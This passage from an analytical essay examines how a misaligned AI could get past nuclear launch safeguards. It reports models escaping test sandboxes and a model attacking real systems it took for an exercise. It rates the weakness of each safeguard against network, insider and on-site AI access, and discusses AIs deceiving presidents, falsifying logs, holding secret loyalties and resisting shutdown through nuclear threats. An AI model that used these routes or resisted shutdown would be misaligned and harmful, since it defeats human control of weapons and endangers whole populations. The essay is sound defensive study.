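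In July 2026, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for data. Neither result affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a billion. One that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* needs about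 10³⁰, and one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰¹. (These numbers only illustrate the growth rates and do not describe the actual attack.)

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards built on structured lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep switching to the new ciphers. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The attack also needs a powerful quantum computer, and nobody is publicly known to have one.

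The other discovery may be more serious, but the public knows much less about it. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

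In a joint statement, the NSA and two other American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The British prime minister's office also considered the danger neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). But the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new ciphers.

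The announcement suited officials, who already wanted organizations to switch faster, and Whitehouse used the news to insist that the existing deadlines "aren't optional". But two governments have confirmed the discovery, and rushing to change ciphers on sensitive networks is expensive and risky, so the NSA probably takes the discovery seriously.

### Ciphers and the authentication of orders

Progress in code-breaking would do little against a PAL that shuts down after a few wrong tries. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows ten attempts, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. A faster computer does not improve those odds, because it still gets only ten guesses.

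An attacker who has a copy of an encrypted or signed message can work on it for months on his own computers without anyone noticing. With a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to sign a message and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. If a mathematical advance lets someone work out the secret key from the public one, that person can sign false messages that pass the check on the first attempt, so limiting the number of attempts doesn't help.

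The United States has not made public how far it relies on ciphers of this kind to authenticate launch orders. If the codes that couriers bring to the crews' safes are truly random, an attacker could not calculate them, and breaking every cipher on the network would not produce a valid order. The ciphers matter more for other tasks, such as protecting communication links, proving that software updates are genuine and encrypting the bomb codes stored at air bases.

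Timing also helps the defender, because a forger has to break a key while it is still in use. Someone who records messages today and decrypts them in ten years will learn old secrets but cannot use an expired key to forge a new order.

No public evidence connects HAWK, the lattice results or the unpublished discovery to any nuclear system. The sensitive networks the NSA warned about presumably include those used for nuclear command, but the agency has not said which systems use the affected ciphers.

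### Zero Energy and an isolated military network

In some ways Zero Energy resembles a military network more than an ordinary company's. All its machines were on site, which AISI called unusual today because most organizations rely on cloud services. Pentagon offices, bases and contractors also have many networks that run standard commercial software. An AI as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would seriously threaten those networks, especially if nobody was watching them closely.

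The result applies much less well to a launch network with no outside connection. AISI gave the models access to Zero Energy from the start, so it did not test whether they could get in from outside. The models succeeded mainly by running experiments, reading the results and trying again over many hours, which they could not do from outside an isolated network. Malicious software carried in on a drive would have to work without that feedback or include an AI that could run on the network's computers.

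Models can learn a great deal about Windows from public documents, but much less about launch equipment, whose manuals are often secret. Some of that equipment is decades old and may contain flaws that nobody has looked for, so secrecy protects it only until someone obtains the manuals or the software.

The goal in Zero Energy was also narrower than a launch. It was administrative control of a relay network, which would not by itself provide an unlock code.

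The test incidents are better evidence than Zero Energy of how isolation fails. For months, Anthropic and its testing partner wrongly believed that their tests had no internet access. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Both environments relied on software settings to separate connected computers. A direct launch cable has no such setting to get wrong, but the military would still have to check after every repair or upgrade that nobody had added another connection.

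## Which safeguards would stop a misaligned AI

Isolation from other networks is one of seven safeguards that recur in the history of launch control, and the value of each depends on what access the AI has. Besides network-level and insider-level access, an AI might have help from people or robots within reach of the weapons or the crews. It could hire, threaten or fool the people, and control the robots.

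In the ratings below, a strong safeguard would probably stop the AI by itself, a partial one would stop some attempts, and a weak one would barely hinder it. The ratings are judgments based on published cases, mostly American.

| Safeguard | Network-level access | Insider-level access | Help on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in the weapon | Strong | Partial: weak if the AI handles the codes | Partial: delays a thief |
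| Unlock code held elsewhere | Strong | Partial: weak if the AI works where the codes are | Strong in a launch center, weak where staff hold the codes |
| Two-person rule | Strong | Weak if both people rely on the AI | Partial: stops one accomplice but not a team |
| Separate custody | Strong | Partial: the AI may advise mounting warheads early | Partial: weak once the helpers hold the warheads |
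| Isolated network | Partial: owners often miss a connection | Weak | Weak |
| Two-sensor check | Strong if people see both sets of data | Weak if the AI combines them | Strong: helpers at one site cannot alter the other's data |
| Human launch authority | Partial: the AI cannot give the order but may mislead the president | Weak against deception | Weak: a thief needs no order |

### Locks, codes and custody

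An AI with only network access cannot reach a bomb's coded lock. If the AI works inside the weapons program, how well the lock protects the bomb depends largely on the AI's job. An AI that manages codes has the code but would still need physical access to the bomb, while one that schedules maintenance has nothing that would open the lock.

If the AI's helpers already have the bomb, the lock delays them, though perhaps for less time than the published estimates for Ukraine's engineers. Missiles on alert do not rely on the lock.

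Moving the Minuteman unlock code out of the launch centers in 1977 probably did more to prevent unauthorized launches than any other change the United States has made. As a result, an AI would gain little from help in a launch center but a great deal from help at a command post that holds the codes. This protection ends once a president sends out a universal unlock code.

Separate custody would be the hardest safeguard for a networked AI to defeat, because the AI would have to get two organizations to act without anyone asking why. It could still fail if leaders acted on bad advice or if custodians changed sides, as custodians in Ukraine did. American missiles on alert do not have this safeguard.

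### People, networks and sensors

The two-person rule is strong when the two people can see different things, or at least inspect the weapon itself. An AI that kept the records could falsify them to mislead every crew, as the crews at Minot were misled by accident. If the AI had human help at the site, the rule would stop a single bribed technician but not a team. If a robot replaced one of the two people, an AI controlling it would need to win over only the other person.

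Isolation gets only a partial rating even against an outsider, because owners often think a system is isolated when it isn't, as Anthropic did with its tests. It does little against an AI that is already inside the system or has someone to carry a drive into it.

An AI may also gain access while it is in use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, advise decision-makers to examine where a system will be used and for what, which tools and connections it will have as a result, and what it is permitted to do with them. They warn that an advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more tools or wider permissions. For example, a maintenance assistant might persuade a busy technician to let it edit records that it could previously only read, which would make it more of an insider without breaking into anything.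 The usual remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires. Launch crews already follow this rule, since they get no unlock code until an order comes.

The two-sensor check depends on people seeing both sets of data. An outsider, or a helper at one radar site, could not easily alter both. But an AI that merged the feeds and wrote the summary could mislead those people without altering either set at the source.

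Officers might trust that AI because it had always been right. But Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key challenges in making AI safe for nuclear decisions. Years of correct reports on routine missile tests would be weak evidence of how the system would handle a crisis, and even weaker evidence of whether it was waiting for one.

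Human launch authority is the rule that a human decides whether to launch. Other safeguards enforce it against forgers and thieves, but no device enforces it against deception. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI in a nuclear command system that shows its operators perfect logs of authentications and of confirmations exchanged with an ally. Meanwhile, the AI discounts what the ally has confirmed, adds threat assessments that nobody authorized, and ends up recommending a preemptive strike while appearing to counsel restraint. They call the result "de facto delegation". The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why even complete logs would not be reassuring if the AI had written them.

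### Four barriers and one shared cause

Suppose four barriers stand between an AI and a launch, and each fails once in 100 attempts (all numbers here are invented). If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 attempts, or once in 100 million. But if a shared cause, such as a corrupted database that every crew consults, also defeats all four barriers once in 1,000 attempts, total failure happens about once in 1,000 attempts, which is 100,000 times as often.

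| Invented case | How often every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent barriers, each failing once in 100 | Once in 100 million |
| The same four barriers, with a shared cause that defeats them all once in 1,000 | About once in 1,000 |
| The shared cause remains, but each barrier is ten times more reliable | About once in 1,000 |
| The shared cause remains, and a fifth barrier that it cannot affect fails once in 100 | About once in 100,000 |

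Making each barrier ten times better barely reduces the remaining risk, because nearly all of it comes from the database. Adding one mediocre barrier that does not use the database cuts the risk a hundredfold.

Testing each barrier separately would probably miss the problem. In 1,000 tries of each barrier, an inspector would see about 11 failures on average, compared with 10 if the barriers were independent, and would put the difference down to chance. Only testing all four together would reveal the problem.

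The once-in-1,000 figure also depends on the shared cause occurring by chance. A capable AI would look for such a cause, as the Fletcher Committee expected a well-prepared person to look for a missile's codes. It is therefore useful to identify any single failure that would defeat all the safeguards.

### Shared causes in the record

In the published cases, safeguards most often share a weakness because they rely on the same information, such as the outdated list at Minot or the false missile counts that one circuit sent to several command posts in June 1980.

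Shared equipment is nearly as common, as with the line that connected all five launch centers at Warren.

Loyalty can also be a shared cause, because units that train together and trust one another tend to hold firm or give way together. The warhead custodians in Ukraine did not defect one at a time, and the Malmstrom officers who cheated on their tests covered for one another.

Nuclear safeguards are designed to let a valid order through. Such an order releases the unlock codes, authorizes both members of a crew to act and directs custodians to hand over warheads. An AI that deceived the president into giving one would therefore get past the lock, the code, the two-person rule and separate custody all at once. Someone who forged an order or stole a bomb would have to defeat at least some of these safeguards separately.

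A crisis can weaken several safeguards at once even if nobody gives a launch order. Leaders may release codes early, mount stored warheads, give commanders authority in advance or, in Russia's case, send the preliminary command. Each step is a reasonable way to make sure the weapons will work if needed, but together they mean that an AI able to frighten two governments for a week would face much weaker safeguards by the end than at the start.

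Relying on one AI model would add another shared cause of failure. If the same model wrote intelligence summaries, reviewed software and kept the maintenance schedule, its flaws or hidden aims would be present in all three. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may be deceived in the same ways. People who check the weapon or the raw data themselves would probably be a better safeguard than a second model.

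### What RAND tested

RAND, a research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario involving nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate.

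The nuclear part covered three routes, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025):

- A government deliberately puts AI into the decision chain.
- An AI deceives the people who decide. The deception may be "soft", such as messages about an adversary that make a strike seem necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data or signals.
- An AI takes control without authorization, most likely through computer connections, at some future time when safeguards are weak.

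The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This is weaker reassurance about nuclear safeguards than it sounds, because the conclusion would stand even if every lock and code failed. Vermeer explained that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive, because humans are too numerous and widely spread. He still called such a war cataclysmic.

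The team also asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. It said that to cause human extinction, an AI would need that objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human help. To cause a single nuclear strike, an AI would not need extinction as its objective or the ability to survive the collapse of society. It would still need control of physical systems and the ability to persuade people, which the safeguards are supposed to deny it.

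### Whether an AI would want a launch

The most obvious reason for an AI not to want a nuclear war is that the war would destroy what it needs to run. Data centers need electricity, spare parts and people to repair them. RAND's team made this point about its pandemic scenario, in which the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

An AI that could already manage without people would have little reason to hurry. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI in control of the world could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. The reply warns that RAND had been too reassuring, but it also implies that launching missiles would be an odd choice, since they would wreck much of what the AI had just gained.

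Neither argument applies to an AI that is losing, such as one that expects its makers to shut it down. It might prefer chaos, or might want two governments to be too busy with each other to deal with it. RAND also noted that nuclear strikes on surviving population centers could make up for a pathogen that was not fully lethal.

A misaligned AI might gain more from threatening a nuclear launch than from carrying one out. Schwartz and Horowitz found that explicit nuclear threats made people more willing to back down, and an AI would not have the human reluctance that makes such threats hard to believe. But to prove its threat was real, the AI would have to show that it controlled a weapon, and doing so would help the owners find the weapon and replace its codes, cut its connection or remove its warhead. The AI could also bluff without controlling any weapon, if the government could not be sure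 the threat was false.

An AI could also threaten to stop a country's weapons from working. LawAI raised the possibility that a state could use AI to disable a rival's arsenal and then threaten a nuclear strike without fear of reprisal. A misaligned AI might try the same for its own purposes. Locks and unlock codes would not protect against this, and might make it easier, since the AI would only have to keep the codes from arriving.

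Some dangerous systems may have no view on nuclear war. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it treated them as part of an exercise. Arguments about a rational AI's goals do not apply to a model that mistakes real missiles for simulated ones.

War games don't settle the question either. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes simulated crises in which models did not automatically jump to all-out war. Most of the crises ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining under severe damage. A critique of Payne's games, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that their simulated accidents could only escalate the conflict, and happened only after a game had reached nuclear levels. That would inflate the rate of the most extreme outcomes, but not how often models first chose to go nuclear.

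The motive arguments lower the odds of a deliberate launch by a patient, well-informed AI. They are too uncertain to replace a safeguard.

### The case that humans will start it

Peter W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine. He gives technical reasons, such as the lack of data from nuclear wars to train on and the ability of opponents to manipulate what an AI sees, but his main argument is political. He says leaders who would not let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice would not let one decide the most important question of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgment. He adds that dictators are even less inclined to share power.

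He added that militaries have little need for AI in nuclear war. They want it to find and hit thousands of moving targets, while nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners usually choose in advance. He cited a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. That is decent evidence about ordinary procurement, but China might not publish requests for its most secret nuclear projects.

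Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that every government would refuse to automate launch. They cite the Soviet dead hand, Perimeter, as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Singer's argument from vanity is weaker for leaders who fear they will be dead or no longer in charge when the decision comes, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for such leaders.

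Singer may well be right about delegation, but his argument does not address the larger danger, which is that a president can follow his own judgment entirely and still be wrong about the facts. Singer wrote in his essay that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

The work that supplies those facts is now opening up to AI. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning as areas that frontier models could transform. Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports that deterrence experts worry officials could come to rely on AI guidance so heavily that they would launch on its recommendation.

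Singer did think AI was making a war started by humans more likely. He blamed the arms race, the confusion that AI adds to a crisis, and AI-enabled weapons such as maneuvering hypersonic gliders, which stay hidden for longer and could leave less than ten minutes for a decision. He wanted arms control to focus on those weapons. More time to decide would also help against a deceptive AI, because officers could make another phone call. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) had already warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

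### Accurate information and bad choices

In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (October 2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin argue that an AI can contribute to a nuclear strike without recommending it or even being wrong. They say it only has to put pressure on people who already cope badly with very large numbers of deaths, a failing they call psychic numbing.

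Their evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose instead to end it with a nuclear strike on a major city, which would save American troops. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million.

The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but the share who supported one of the two strikes rose to 40 percent. Most of them chose the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 and looked moderate by comparison.

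This was a survey of the public about an imaginary war, and a president would have advisers and much more at stake. But it is directly relevant to an AI that drafts options. Such an AI could make a terrible option more attractive by adding a much worse one to the list. Checking its facts would not catch this, because every number on the page could be true. A human staff officer could do the same, but people with different views usually argue over a list of options before it reaches the president. An AI might produce the list in seconds, without that debate.

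An incident in 2026 showed how fast people can act on a bad report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described how a report circulated in the American military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military began making plans in response. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quoted a description of the report as "entirely false". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the tech world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one.

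The account comes from unnamed sources and concerns a conventional operation, far short of a launch order. Nothing suggests that the AI meant to deceive anyone. But a false claim reached military planning between two nuclear powers, and no lock or code blocked it. An AI that wanted that result could have written a more careful report.

### Secret loyalties

Forethought worries that someone might build military AI to secretly serve a particular actor. Its *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal system as one that somebody has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. This differs from misalignment because at least one person wanted the behavior. In both cases, the staff who work beside the system are trusting an insider whose aims they do not know.

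Forethought's 2025 report on coups did not examine launch safeguards, but two of its points apply here. An organization might derive its entire AI workforce from a few compromised systems, so its AI systems could all fail for the same reason. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass on a secret loyalty, so reviewing only the newest model might miss the source.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models in ways that escape black-box audits, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. They also report that one widely used model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior is far from sabotage, and they think defenses are possible.

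Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* gives the example of a loyal model that might go "blind" when analyzing intelligence that would incriminate its favored actor. The essay argues that government testers have good reason to look for models that favor a company or a foreign power, but that the executive branch has no incentive to look for models that favor itself. In the United States, this would matter for the one safeguard that no device enforces. If AI systems loyal to a president took over jobs around the launch decision, they would be unlikely to raise the doubts that an officer might.

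### Deceiving people or defeating locks

Much of the disagreement is about whether it is easier to deceive people than to defeat locks. RAND's team included deception among the routes it considered, but judged them all by whether humanity would survive. Singer trusts leaders to rely on their own judgment. Slovic and Lin think that judgment is the weak point, and Forethought expects the deceiver to already be on the staff.

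Officers rejected false warnings of attack in 1979 and 1980, and Petrov rejected another in 1983, but at Minot everyone believed an incorrect document. The officers who rejected the warnings had a reason to doubt them, and in the American cases they also had other data, while the people at Minot had neither. None of these errors was a deliberate deception, so the successes probably overstate how well officers would detect one.

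Locks have the better record in one respect, since the published cases include no unauthorized nuclear detonation or launch. But few people ever tried, and the military spent decades testing and improving the locks. It has spent much less effort testing whether a president's advisers can tell that an AI is steering them. Deception would probably be easier for an AI than defeating the locks if it had a trusted role and days or weeks to work in. Deception would be much harder in the few minutes after a missile warning because of the separate sensors.

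The other dispute is over whether the barriers will stay independent. RAND's finding refers to existing constraints, and Singer assumes that the old command system will change slowly. Relying on either is reasonable for the launch equipment, but less so for the surrounding software, which the Pentagon is changing quickly and connecting more widely.

AI could also add barriers. Lin (2025) thought it could strengthen human control of nuclear weapons in some settings, and he favored starting with uses that operators could isolate if they failed. An AI would be an extra barrier if a base could switch it off and still check its warheads, codes and warnings by hand, but not if those checks depended on it.
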